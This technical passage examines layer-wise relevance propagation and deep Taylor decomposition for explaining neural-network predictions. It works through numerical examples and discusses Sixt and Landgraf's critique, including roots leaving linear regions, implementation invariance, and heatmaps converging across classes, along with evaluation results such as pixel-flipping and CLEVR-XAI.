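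Bley and colleagues measured accuracy by removing features in order of their scores, filling in plausible replacement values and recording how soon the predicted class changed. Of the 11 datasets they tested, their method was best or second best on 8 for SVMs. For k-nearest neighbours, it beat both occlusion and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on 9. The largest differences were on images. On a set of chest X-rays, it scored 0.189, compared with 0.850 for SHAP and 0.880 for occlusion (lower is better). The method took as much computation as running the original classifier twice.

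These tests are better than the visual comparisons of 2015, but they do not isolate the effect of the relevance model. Gradient × input already did better on the rewritten SVMs than on the original ones, because the rewriting removes misleading peaks near the training points. Adding the propagation rules improved the results again. That second gain combines the effects of the pooling shares, the relevance model and the choice of η, so we can't tell how much of it depends on holding the factor constant.

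## When the layer-wise method reduces to gradient × input

For one propagation rule, the layer-by-layer calculation returns exactly gradient × input, even though expanding one neuron at a time was supposed to avoid the noisy gradient of the whole network. Sixt and Landgraf prove more generally that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the exact layer-by-layer expansion gives the network's gradient multiplied by the displacement from the root. If the root points move with the input, they argue, the theory can justify virtually any heatmap. They were trying to explain an earlier finding by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that the heatmaps of many such methods do not depend on a network's later layers.

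### How the activations cancel

The rule in question is LRP-0, which divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributes to its weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above. This is the z rule with the bias bⱼ added to the denominator. Many descriptions use the two rules' names interchangeably, but the bias affects the relevance scores.

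Suppose every neuron in the upper layer has a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, so Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is f and whose derivative is 1. For an active ReLU neuron, zⱼ and aⱼ are the same number, so they cancel:

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The sum includes only the active neurons, because inactive neurons have zero relevance. By the chain rule, this sum is the derivative ∂f/∂aᵢ. The relevances in the lower layer therefore have the same form, and we can repeat the argument down to the inputs, where it gives gradient × input. Sixt and Landgraf trace this observation to the 2016 paper on DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues.

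In the example network, the hidden neurons contribute 6 and −2 to the output of 4, so their relevances are 6 and −2. The inputs contribute 4 and −1 to h₁, whose activation is 2. Dividing these contributions by 2 and multiplying by 6 gives 12 and −3. For h₂, the contributions are −2 and 3, the activation is 1 and the relevance is −2, which gives 4 and −6. Adding the results for each input gives (16, −9), the same as gradient × input, and again leaves out the −3 due to the bias of h₁.

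The z rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, so we divide the contributions to h₁ by 3 instead of 2. The shares from h₁ become 8 and −2, and the totals become (12, −8), which sum to the output of 4. In effect, the z rule is gradient × input with everything that passes through h₁ multiplied by 2/3, which is h₁'s activation divided by the sum of the contributions to it. This ratio can be very large. If a neuron's contributions sum to 0.1 and a positive bias of 1.9 raises its activation to 2, the ratio is 20. Sarpong and Commey warn that the rule is numerically unstable when the denominator is near zero.

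The ε rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator to prevent this. If the denominator also contains the bias, the rule is equivalent to gradient × input with the gradient through each active neuron j multiplied by aⱼ/(aⱼ + ε). This factor reduces the contribution of weakly active neurons. It approaches 1 as ε goes to zero, so the result approaches gradient × input.

The following table applies one rule to both layers of the example.

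| Rule | Relevance of h₁ and h₂ | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, with biases in the denominators | 6, −2 | 16, −9 | 7 |
| z rule (γ = 0) | 6, −2 | 12, −8 | 4 |
| γ rule with γ = 1 | 4.8, −0.8 | about 5.89, −1.89 | 4 |
| z⁺ rule (γ → ∞) | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 |

Only the first row of the table, LRP-0, is equivalent to gradient × input. People sometimes wrongly conclude from this result that layer-wise relevance propagation in general, or even deep Taylor decomposition, is too. Sixt and Landgraf's general result is about the exact recursion, which treats relevance at every layer as a function and differentiates it. This recursion is different from all four rows of the table.

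### The exact recursion

Let Rⱼ(a) be the relevance of an upper neuron j as a function of the activations a in the layer below. The exact recursion expands this function around a root ã⁽ʲ⁾ and adds up the terms that belong to lower neuron k:

Rₖ(a) = Σⱼ (∂Rⱼ/∂aₖ at ã⁽ʲ⁾) · (aₖ − ãₖ⁽ʲ⁾)

The root may depend on a but must differ from it. As with a single expansion, the root must also lie in the same linear region as a, which here is a linear region of the relevance function.

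Their first proposition is that the linear regions of the relevance functions are never larger than those of the network above the layer in question. The proof starts at the output, where relevance is the network's output, so the two regions coincide. It then works down. At each lower layer, the root has to be valid for the relevance function above, which already has all the boundaries between linear regions that the layers above it have. Dividing the network into layers therefore does not enlarge the region in which to search for a root. This undermines one reason for working layer by layer, which was that the search region for the whole network was too small.

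The proposition is about all the relevances in a layer taken together, but a single neuron's relevance can be linear over a larger region than the network's output. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, as in the one-layer derivation, so the relevance of h₁ is its activation. At (0.6, 0.1), h₂ is off and the network's gradient is (2, −1), whereas at (2, 1) both neurons are on and the gradient is (1, 2). These points are in different linear regions of the network, but an expansion of h₁ at (0.6, 0.1) still gives its exact value at (2, 1), because h₁ is active at both points and does not depend on h₂. So separate roots help when the neurons do not interact in higher layers, but in the full example network they do interact. Under the z⁺ rule, the relevance of h₁ is the network's whole output, and its linear region is the same as the network's.

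### Fixed roots and the product rule

The second proposition of Sixt and Landgraf concerns roots that are locally constant, meaning that they do not move when the layer's input changes slightly. In that case, the score of each input is

Rᵢ(x) = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

plus the relevance at x̃, which is zero if x̃ is a true root. If the origin is a valid root, the displacement is the input itself and the result is gradient × input.

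The proof uses the product rule, and a chain of two functions with one number at each stage shows how it works. Let the output be g(h(x)). The relevance of the middle stage is its Taylor term around a root h̃, which may depend on h:

R(h) = g′(h̃) · (h − h̃)

To pass this relevance down to x, we need its derivative. Both factors can change with h, so there are two terms:

R′(h) = g″(h̃) · h̃′ · (h − h̃) + g′(h̃) · (1 − h̃′)

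Here h̃′ is the rate at which the root moves as h changes. For a ReLU function, g″ is zero within a linear region, so the first term disappears. If the root is also fixed, h̃′ is zero and only g′(h̃) remains, which equals g′(h) because both points are in the same region. Expanding R(h(x)) around x̃ then gives g′ · h′ · (x − x̃), where g′ · h′ is the derivative of the whole network by the chain rule. With many neurons per layer, the same steps produce sums of such products, which add up to the full gradient.

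We can check this on the example by choosing (2/3, 1) as the root of the output neuron, since 3·(2/3) − 2·1 = 0. If this root is fixed, the relevance functions of the hidden neurons are

R₁ = 3h₁ − 2 and R₂ = 2 − 2h₂

At the actual input, where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, these are 4 and 0. The slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are (6, −3) for R₁ and (2, −6) for R₂. They add up to (8, −9), the network's gradient. A different fixed hidden root would change the constants in R₁ and R₂ but not their slopes, so the total slope would be the same.

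h₂ has no relevance at this input but still contributes a slope of (2, −6). The practical backward pass would send nothing through h₂, because it passes on only the value of the relevance. The exact recursion also accounts for how the relevance would change.

For the input layer, we can use the root (1.2, 11/15), where the output just reaches zero while h₂ stays at 1. If both hidden neurons use this root, the scores are 8 · 0.8 = 6.4 and −9 · 4/15 = −2.4, which sum to 4. Expanding the whole network once around the same point gives the same scores, so the layer-by-layer calculation adds nothing here.

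Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed roots a reasonable and even desirable choice. For example, searching for a root once in each linear region and reusing it for every input there would save computation. The root could jump between regions, since the theory does not require it to vary continuously. But the resulting heatmaps would contain the same noisy gradient as the simpler methods, and deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to be more stable.

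### Roots that move with the input

If the roots move, the factor (1 − h̃′) remains. A true root cannot move within a linear region when there is a single neuron, because a sloping line crosses zero only once, but with several neurons it can move along a line or plane of roots. Sixt and Landgraf show in their third proposition that the root's derivative then enters the scores.

The z⁺ rule has a moving root. For the output neuron of the example, it lowers h₁ until the output is zero and leaves h₂ alone, so its root is (2h₂/3, h₂). At the actual input this is (2/3, 1), the same point as the fixed root above. The hidden relevances are also the same, 4 and 0. But as functions they are now

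R₁ = 3h₁ − 2h₂ and R₂ = 0

The slopes of R₁ with respect to the inputs are (8, −9) instead of (6, −3).

This changes the heatmap. Suppose each hidden neuron has its own root at the input layer. We use (1.2, 0.73) for h₁ with both the fixed and the moving hidden root. Since h₂ has no relevance at (2, 1), its root can be so close to the input that its contribution is negligible. The scores are 6 · 0.8 = 4.8 and −3 · 0.27 = −0.8 with the fixed hidden root, and 6.4 and −2.4 with the moving one. The roots and hidden relevances are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because just one of the hidden roots would move if h₂ changed.

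Sixt and Landgraf call this a "backdoor." A user can change a root's derivative without moving the root and get a different heatmap. They conclude that the derivative can influence the result arbitrarily and that any explanation could therefore be justified.

But the derivative is still constrained. If the hidden root remains a root as the input changes, the hidden relevances add up to the output for every nearby input, so their slopes must add up to the network's gradient. In both versions above, the slopes of R₁ and R₂ sum to (8, −9). A moving root can therefore only transfer slope between hidden neurons. If both neurons used the same root at the input layer, this transfer would cancel and the scores would be gradient × (input − root) in either case. Deep Taylor decomposition normally combines moving roots with a separate root for each neuron, which prevents this cancellation, so the criticism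 still applies to it.

#### Smooth activation functions

Linear regions are a problem only because a ReLU's slope changes abruptly at zero. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth alternative that looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. It would not confine the root to a small region, but a good approximation may then need many higher-order terms.

The fourth proposition describes another obstacle. For a smooth function, g″ is not zero, so the first term of the product rule remains. The next layer down differentiates this term again, giving a third derivative, and a network with n layers can produce derivatives up to order n. Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how these long products of higher derivatives behave. The formula also contains h̃′, so a fixed root avoids the problem. But softplus has a more basic difficulty because it is positive everywhere and never reaches zero.

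### Does this apply to the practical method?

Sixt and Landgraf analyse the exact recursion because it is the most general form of the theory, and they expect their results to hold for all the propagation rules. However, the practical rules come from the training-free model, which is not a special case of the exact recursion. This model treats the factor cₖ as a constant, equal to its value for the actual input. It therefore never differentiates cₖ or the root in the layer above, so the root's derivative cannot affect the scores.

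The second proposition doesn't apply to the z⁺ rule because the rule's root moves with the input and because the practical method holds the factor constant. The z⁺ rule matches gradient × input only in special cases, such as a network with no negative weights and no biases, where the z⁺ rule, the z rule and LRP-0 are all the same.

The third proposition does not fully cover an exact version of the z⁺ rule either. The proof assumes that relevance functions in a ReLU network have no curvature, but a root that moves with the input can introduce curvature. For a neuron max(0, u + v − w) with non-negative inputs u, v and w, the z⁺ rule assigns u the relevance u(u + v − w)/(u + v), which is curved whenever the neuron is active and both v and w are positive. A curved function has hardly any other points with the same gradient, so a root that satisfies the theory's conditions may not exist one layer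 down.

A rule is not better just because it avoids gradient × input. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₂), and an output neuron that subtracts the second from the first. For positive inputs, the output is x₁, so x₂ has no effect. At (1, 1), LRP-0 gives (1, 0). The z⁺ rule ignores the subtraction, assigns all the relevance to the first hidden neuron and divides it equally between the inputs, which gives (0.5, 0.5). Sarpong and Commey note in general terms that under certain rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, an input with no influence can still receive relevance. Gradient × input never does this, because the derivative for such an input is zero.

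Freezing cₖ also leaves the theory open to the criticism that it is under-constrained, because the practical method still allows a free choice of search direction for each neuron. In his doctoral thesis, Sixt (2024) summarises deep Taylor decomposition as "either under-constrained or reduced to the simpler gradient x input method". For the practical z⁺ rule, only the first half of this summary is correct, and only in the sense that the choice of rule is free. Once the rule is chosen, the heatmap is fully determined.

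### Can the theory justify any heatmap?

"Any explanation" is a strong claim, since users of the method also require a root to be a possible input and scores not to be negative. To see what these conditions exclude in the example, suppose both inputs are pixels between 0 and 3 and the z⁺ rule has assigned all the relevance to h₁, so we are dividing the true relevance function 8x₁ − 9x₂ − 3. The roots that are possible images and touch the input's linear region lie on the line segment from (0.6, 0.2) to (3, 2.33). They give scores from (11.2, −7.2) to (−8, 12).

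The domain and the linear region exclude everything beyond these limits. Positivity then removes most of the remaining range but still allows every split of 4 into two non-negative parts. The root (1.5, 1) gives (4, 0), the root (2, 1.44) gives (0, 4), and the points between them give all the other consistent heatmaps. For this input, the theory can therefore justify any consistent heatmap, but not every heatmap.

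The conditions can exclude more when there are many pixels. In a single expansion, a pixel's score is its slope times its displacement, so it cannot exceed the size of the slope times the distance the pixel can move. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a pixel has a slope of 0.01, it can receive at most 0.01. The trivial heatmap that assigns the entire score to the first pixel is therefore impossible unless the output is very sensitive to that pixel. A pixel that is already 0 cannot move lower, so it cannot receive a positive score if its slope is positive. These limits apply separately to each expansion, but a pixel can still collect relevance from many neurons.

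So the conditions exclude some heatmaps, but they do not select one, as a theoretical foundation would need to. The two main criticisms are compatible, even though the first proposition implies that roots are confined to a small area and the third implies that there is too much choice. Even a short piece of a line contains infinitely many roots, and a confined root can still move quickly when the input changes. But in a deep network, a neuron's linear region may contain no root at all, and then the strict theory justifies no heatmap.

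### Roots at the hinge and roots in other regions

Sixt and Landgraf's objection to using the origin as a root does not affect the roots that the rules use for a single neuron, because those roots are at the hinge and we approach them from the active side. In a network without biases, we can approach the origin the same way, as in the derivation of gradient × input.

The objection becomes serious when the neuron feeds into others. In the example, the w² rule places the root of h₁ at (1.2, 1.4). There, h₁ is 0 and h₂ has risen to 3, so the output neuron's weighted sum is −6. The network therefore outputs 0, and its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero at nearby points where h₁ is active. At (1.21, 1.395), for example, h₁ is 0.025, but the output neuron is still off.

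The z, z⁺ and z^B roots of h₁ have the same problem. Of the points where h₁ reaches zero, only the corner at (0.6, 0.2), where h₂ also reaches zero, touches the input's linear region. None of the four rules chooses this point, and it is further from the input than any of their roots.

The training-free model expands the relevance neuron, not the network. The relevance neuron is a single ReLU, so its expansion at (1.2, 1.4) is exact. The error comes from treating the factor c₁ as constant, when it has fallen from 2 to 0 by the time the search reaches this root. If a root lies outside the network's linear region, the relevance neuron may therefore no longer resemble the function it replaces.

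#### How often roots leave the region

Sixt and Landgraf tested how often this happens in a small, untrained network with three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU. The input and every layer had 10 dimensions. The weights were random, and the biases were zero or negative, as the original method recommends. The researchers drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1, computed the roots explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

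If the roots satisfied the theory, the gradients at the root and the input would match in 100% of cases. None of the rules the researchers tested (LRP-0, γ, w² and z⁺) achieved this. For the γ rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched for 38.70% of the roots. The share of valid roots may be even lower, because two separate linear regions can have the same gradient, and the researchers did not check whether a path connected the root to the input. In addition, 13.85% of the γ roots gave exactly the same network output as the original input. A root is supposed to be a point where the evidence is gone, so comparing the input with one of these roots cannot explain the output.

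Sixt and Landgraf wanted to show that nothing in the method keeps the roots in the right region, and an untrained network is enough for that. Their experiment does not measure how often the roots leave that region in a trained image classifier. They expect deeper networks to do worse, but they base this on the worst-case number of linear regions. The test can also be stricter than necessary, since a neuron's expansion may stay exact when an unrelated neuron switches off and changes the network's gradient.

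The tested points may also not have been the roots that the derivation calls for, because the published pseudocode bases the length of the step on the neuron's relevance, whereas the derivation uses its activation. For h₁ and the w² rule, the activation of 2 gives the root (1.2, 1.4), while the relevance of 4 doubles the step and gives (0.4, 1.8), well past the hinge. The input scores are (3.2, 0.8) either way, because the longer step makes up for using the original weights instead of the rescaled ones. The researchers checked their code against Captum, a standard library of explanation methods, and the results differed by less than 10⁻⁸, but this check compares only scores, not the positions of the roots. The percentages might be different for roots at the hinge, although the example shows that those can also be in the wrong region.

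### The Taylor argument as a guide to designing rules

How much these problems matter depends on what people use the theory for. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that layer-wise relevance propagation corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition "in some cases". Holzinger and colleagues go further in a 2022 overview, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, where they claim that the theoretical underpinning makes the method "trustworthy and robust". The propositions, the experiment and the example are good reasons to reject this inference. A rule can have a Taylor derivation and still rank the inputs wrongly, and other rules with equally good derivations can rank them differently.

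The Taylor argument is more defensible as an aid to designing rules. In the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues describe their approach as inspired by divide and conquer, since a deep network consists of many simpler functions. Sixt and Landgraf find this too vague to justify the recursion, and it is too vague to serve as a proof. It has been more successful as a design method, where it turns a propagation rule into a claim about a reference point, and we can check whether that point makes sense. This check shows that the w² rule does not suit ReLU activations, which its formula alone does not reveal. The same reasoning led to the z^B rule and PatternAttribution.

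This kind of guidance still leaves several rules to choose from. According to Sixt and Landgraf, a 2019 overview of layer-wise relevance propagation by Montavon and colleagues recommends combining LRP-0, the ε rule and the γ rule in one network. Its reasons include "spurious variations" in the gradient and the "spreading of relevance". It also advises users to inspect the layers of their network and to ask people what kind of explanation they understand best. Sixt and Landgraf object that this leaves the choice of rule to the user. It does, but that is not unusual for an engineering tool, and it is reasonable if independent tests support the choice.

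Sarpong and Commey report that using different rules in different layers gives heatmaps that are empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule. One such combination, from 2020, uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers below them. If the denominators include the biases, the activations in the fully connected part cancel as before. The relevance that reaches the last convolutional layer is then exactly gradient × activation, and only the rest of the backward pass differs from a gradient method. So in this case, part of the improvement over using the z⁺ rule everywhere comes from using the gradient in the fully connected layers.

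Recent users often treat the choice of rule as an empirical one. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls α, β, γ and ε free "interpretability-hyperparameters", to be set or optimised. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the rules on artificial graphs containing a planted pattern, so the correct explanation was known. For three kinds of structured pattern, the network classified every test graph correctly. The ε and γ rules always gave the highest score to a node in the pattern and placed about 93–98% of the relevance on the pattern's nodes. The αβ and z⁺ rules were clearly worse, especially when the pattern was spread over several nodes. Their top-scoring node was correct only about 60–64% of the time, and they placed about 55–67% of the relevance on the right nodes. All the rules had difficulty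 with a fourth, very sparse pattern, but the network itself was only about 80% accurate there.

Under the domain argument, the z⁺ rule is the recommended choice for ReLU activations, but on these graphs it did worse than the ε rule, which can be very close to gradient × input in a ReLU network. The patterns were artificial, and a rule that works well on small graphs may not be the best one for photographs. Still, this is a reason not to choose a rule by its Taylor derivation alone. The researchers used the ε rule for the rest of their work because of its performance.

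## How the two kinds of heatmap behave

Deep Taylor heatmaps change more smoothly with the input than gradient × input heatmaps do. But unlike gradient × input heatmaps, they can change when we rebuild the network without changing its predictions, and in deep networks they can be almost identical for every class. These results are for the usual combination of rules, with the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers and a rule suited to the input domain in the first layer.

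### Smoothness near a tie

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that two nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations. They measure how far a method departs from this by the largest value of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of different inputs x and x′. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs.

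Their example is a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

f = max(0, ½·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½·max(0, x₁ + x₂))

When x₁ is larger, the middle neuron is off and the other two contribute ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½(x₁ + x₂) = x₁. The gradient is (1, 0), so gradient × input gives (x₁, 0). When x₂ is larger, gradient × input gives (0, x₂).

For deep Taylor decomposition, we use the z⁺ rule in both layers because the inputs cannot be negative. All the output weights are positive, so each hidden neuron's relevance equals its contribution to the output. When x₁ is larger, the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) passes all of its relevance, ½(x₁ − x₂), to x₁, the only input with a positive weight. The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂) passes ½x₁ to x₁ and ½x₂ to x₂. The scores are therefore (x₁ − x₂/2, x₂/2).

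Moving the input from (2.01, 2) to (2, 2.01) leaves the output unchanged. Gradient × input jumps from (2.01, 0) to (0, 2.01), while deep Taylor goes from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01). The ratio above is about 284 for gradient × input and 1.41 for deep Taylor. For pairs of inputs closer to the tie, the gradient × input ratio can be arbitrarily large, but the deep Taylor ratio never exceeds √2.

The jump is not necessarily a mistake. At (3, 2), a small change in x₂ has no effect on the output, and a score of zero reflects this. Deep Taylor gives x₂ a score of 1, which makes sense only if we consider a larger change. If we removed x₁, for example, the output would be 2 because of x₂.

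Montavon and colleagues also tested whether relevance scores change continuously in a convolutional network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They moved a digit 2 from left to right across the image and added up the relevance in each quadrant. The network's output varied relatively little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition varied strongly. Only the deep Taylor scores were reasonably continuous. The example uses only one digit, but it fits what we know about noisy gradients.

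Smoothness alone is a weak requirement, since dividing the output equally among all the inputs also gives a perfectly smooth heatmap. A method can produce smooth heatmaps because it captures something stable about the network or because it ignores most of the network.

### Pixel-flipping

To check whether the highlighted pixels matter, Montavon and colleagues used pixel-flipping. They set the 4 × 4 patch with the highest relevance to black, recorded the network's score and repeated this with the next patch. If the heatmap highlights the pixels that matter, the score drops quickly and the area under the score curve is small. Deep Taylor did better than sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition in the case they show, which uses the same MNIST network.

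The result depends partly on how pixels are removed. Turning them black works fairly well for MNIST because the background is already black, but a black square in a photograph is a new object with sharp edges. The score may then fall because the image no longer resembles the training data. Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping the altered images as realistic as possible.

Pixel-flipping also uses only the order of the scores. At (3, 2), the heatmaps (3, 0) and (2, 1) both rank x₁ first, so we remove x₁ first in both cases and get identical curves. We therefore can't use the test to decide whether x₂ should get a third of the relevance or none.

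Another problem is that pixel-flipping measures how the prediction changes, which is closer to "what makes this image more/less a car?" than to the question deep Taylor is supposed to answer. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out this mismatch in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. A good result is still useful evidence, because removing the pixels responsible for a score should usually lower it. But a method can also do well by finding the pixels where changes most easily disrupt the prediction.

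### The same function from a different network

We can compute the larger of two positive numbers with a simpler network:

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂)

If x₁ is larger, the output is x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron is off and the output is x₂. This network makes the same predictions as the tutorial's network for every positive input.

But the deep Taylor heatmap is different. At (3, 2), the hidden activations are 1 and 2. The z⁺ rule passes the 1 to x₁ and the 2 to x₂, so the scores are (1, 2) instead of (2, 1). The input that determines the output now has the lower score. Swapping the roles of x₁ and x₂ in the formula gives a third network with the same predictions and yet another heatmap.

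| Network | Hidden activations at (3, 2) | Deep Taylor | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial's network | 1, 0, 5 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₁) | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

A method has *implementation invariance* if it gives the same heatmap for any two networks that compute the same function. Deep Taylor decomposition lacks this property, while gradient × input has it because a derivative depends only on the function.

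*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the failure of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to its discrete gradients, which do not follow the chain rule. By the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of the layers gives the derivative of the whole function, whatever the layers compute in between. This is not guaranteed for the shares in the z⁺ rule. But the claim does not hold for the whole LRP family, since LRP-0 with biases in the denominators equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, so it is invariant.

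A heatmap can be smooth without depending on how the network is built, as Shapley values show. They average an input's effect over every order in which we could add the inputs, here starting from zero. If we add x₁ first, the output rises from 0 to 3 and x₂ adds nothing, which gives (3, 0). If we add x₂ first, it contributes 2 and x₁ contributes 1, which gives (1, 2). The average is (2, 1), and it changes smoothly as the inputs change. The three networks in the table happen to produce these three results, so in this example the wiring determines whether the heatmap matches one of the two orders or their average, while Shapley values always give the average.

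Someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to know which inputs mattered to the prediction, and would not expect the ranking to reverse when an engineer rewrites the network without changing its function. One could defend deep Taylor by saying that it explains the computation as well as the function, since x₂ does pass through a neuron of its own in the second network. Pixel-flipping does detect the problem in this example. With scores of (1, 2), it removes x₂ first, which leaves the output at 3, whereas removing x₁ lowers it to 2.

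It is hard to know how much this matters in trained image classifiers. The deep Taylor heatmaps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet are similar, which could mean that construction has little effect in practice, but there is good evidence that the heatmaps leave out much of how networks differ.

### How relevance loses track of the class

We can write the z⁺ rule as a matrix multiplication. Each layer has a matrix Z whose entries are the fractions of relevance that each upper neuron passes to each lower neuron. The heatmap is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the top:

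R = Z₁Z₂⋯Zₙ · Rₜₒₚ

Every fraction is zero or positive, and if there are no positive biases, the fractions from each neuron sum to 1. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

Z = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the vector is (1, 0). One layer down it is (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). After five layers it is (0.50016, 0.49984). If all the relevance starts at the second neuron, the vector goes from (0, 1) to (0.49984, 0.50016) over the same five layers. Each layer divides the difference between the two vectors by five, so after five layers they are almost identical.

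Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. The columns of a non-negative matrix are vectors with no negative entries, and they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces mixtures of these columns, which stay inside the cone. Under some conditions on the matrices, the cone keeps shrinking towards a single line as more matrices are multiplied. The product then approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The result points in the same direction whatever relevance we put in at the top, and only its length can change. People normally rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the difference in length too.

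The conditions exclude matrices that do not mix relevance, such as one that passes each neuron's relevance to a single neuron in the layer below. Convolutional layers lie between this case and full mixing. A layer of 1 × 1 filters combines the channels at each location but keeps the locations separate, so convergence happens only within each location. Overlapping filters also mix neighbouring locations, but more slowly than fully connected layers do.

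The heatmap still depends on both the network and the image, because the matrices contain the lower layers' weights and the activations for that image. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a car will still get different heatmaps. But the heatmap loses the influence of the upper layers, including the final layer, which decides between "dog" and "car".

### Measuring the loss

The theorem is about an infinite sequence of matrices, so Sixt and colleagues also measured what happens in real networks. They used a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10, and two large ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They tested each network on 200 validation images.

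One test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. It measured their similarity with SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. For methods that converge, including deep Taylor, the SSIM was very close to 1. For the others, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.

In their clearest example, they used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain one image twice, once for "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". After they rescaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference was 0.000371. Comparing the two heatmaps would therefore not show which parts of the picture looked like a cat and which looked like a dog.

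Sixt and colleagues also applied a randomisation test proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and compares the new heatmaps with the original. An explanation that depends on the trained weights should change. Deep Taylor heatmaps stayed similar even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Their sign sometimes flipped, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted heatmap with the original and kept the higher of the two similarity scores.

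In the most direct measurement, Sixt and colleagues kept the network unchanged, inserted two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, propagated both downwards, and measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They used five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths. Most of the methods they tested that modify the backward pass reached at least 0.99. Even in the small six-layer network, the median for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

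In convolutional layers, they computed this cosine separately at each location. A value near 1 therefore means the upper layers cannot change how relevance is divided among the channels at that location, but they may still make one location brighter than another. This distinction matters when different layers use different rules.

#### Why gradients and DeepLIFT escape

The gradient is also a product of one matrix per layer, but its matrices contain negative weights, so the argument about a shrinking cone does not apply. For example, the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] also passes on all the relevance it receives, but applying it five times turns (1, 0) into (16.5, −15.5) and (0, 1) into (−15.5, 16.5). These results are further apart than the starting points, and their entries are much larger in magnitude than their total, which is still 1. This may help explain why heatmaps with negative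 relevance are often noisy.

Negative entries do not always prevent convergence. The αβ rule subtracts a share for negative contributions, yet it still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Raising the values to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened convergence on VGG-16, but it remained considerable on ResNet-50. Large enough values prevent convergence but make the heatmaps rather noisy.

DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input, was the only modified backward method that clearly did not converge. (The z rule did not converge either, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method because of its relationship to gradient × input.) DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other when they pass through a layer. When the researchers removed this interaction to test whether it was the reason, DeepLIFT converged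 as the theory predicted. This test is stronger evidence than the comparison between methods because it changes only the suspected cause.

### A test with known answers

Deep Taylor heatmaps can do very well in tests where researchers know where the evidence is, which is surprising if the heatmaps barely depend on the class. Arras and colleagues built a dataset called CLEVR-XAI for such tests. Its 10,000 computer-generated images each show 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. A network has to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good explanation should put its relevance on the sphere.

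They explained the answers of a relation network, which compares pairs of locations in the image and takes the question into account. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. These questions concern a single object, so there is little doubt about which pixels should matter. For the correctly answered questions, the researchers calculated the fraction of each heatmap's relevance that lay on that object.

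| Method | All target objects | Objects larger than 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor (z⁺ rule, with z^B at the input) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Deep Taylor has a large advantage over the gradient methods for small objects and a smaller one for large objects. Unlike pixel-flipping, the test uses unaltered images and the original network.

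The absolute numbers should be read with care because Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of every method on the benchmark itself, which affects some methods much more than others. For example, integrated gradients got 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with black. The best ways of combining the colour channels also squared the relevance scores, which gives extra weight to the brightest parts of a heatmap. Gradient × input was also at a disadvantage because the grey background did not have a value of zero, and Arras and colleagues expect that it would have done better with centred pixel values. Still, none of this explains how a heatmap that did not depend on the question could have highlighted the right object so often.

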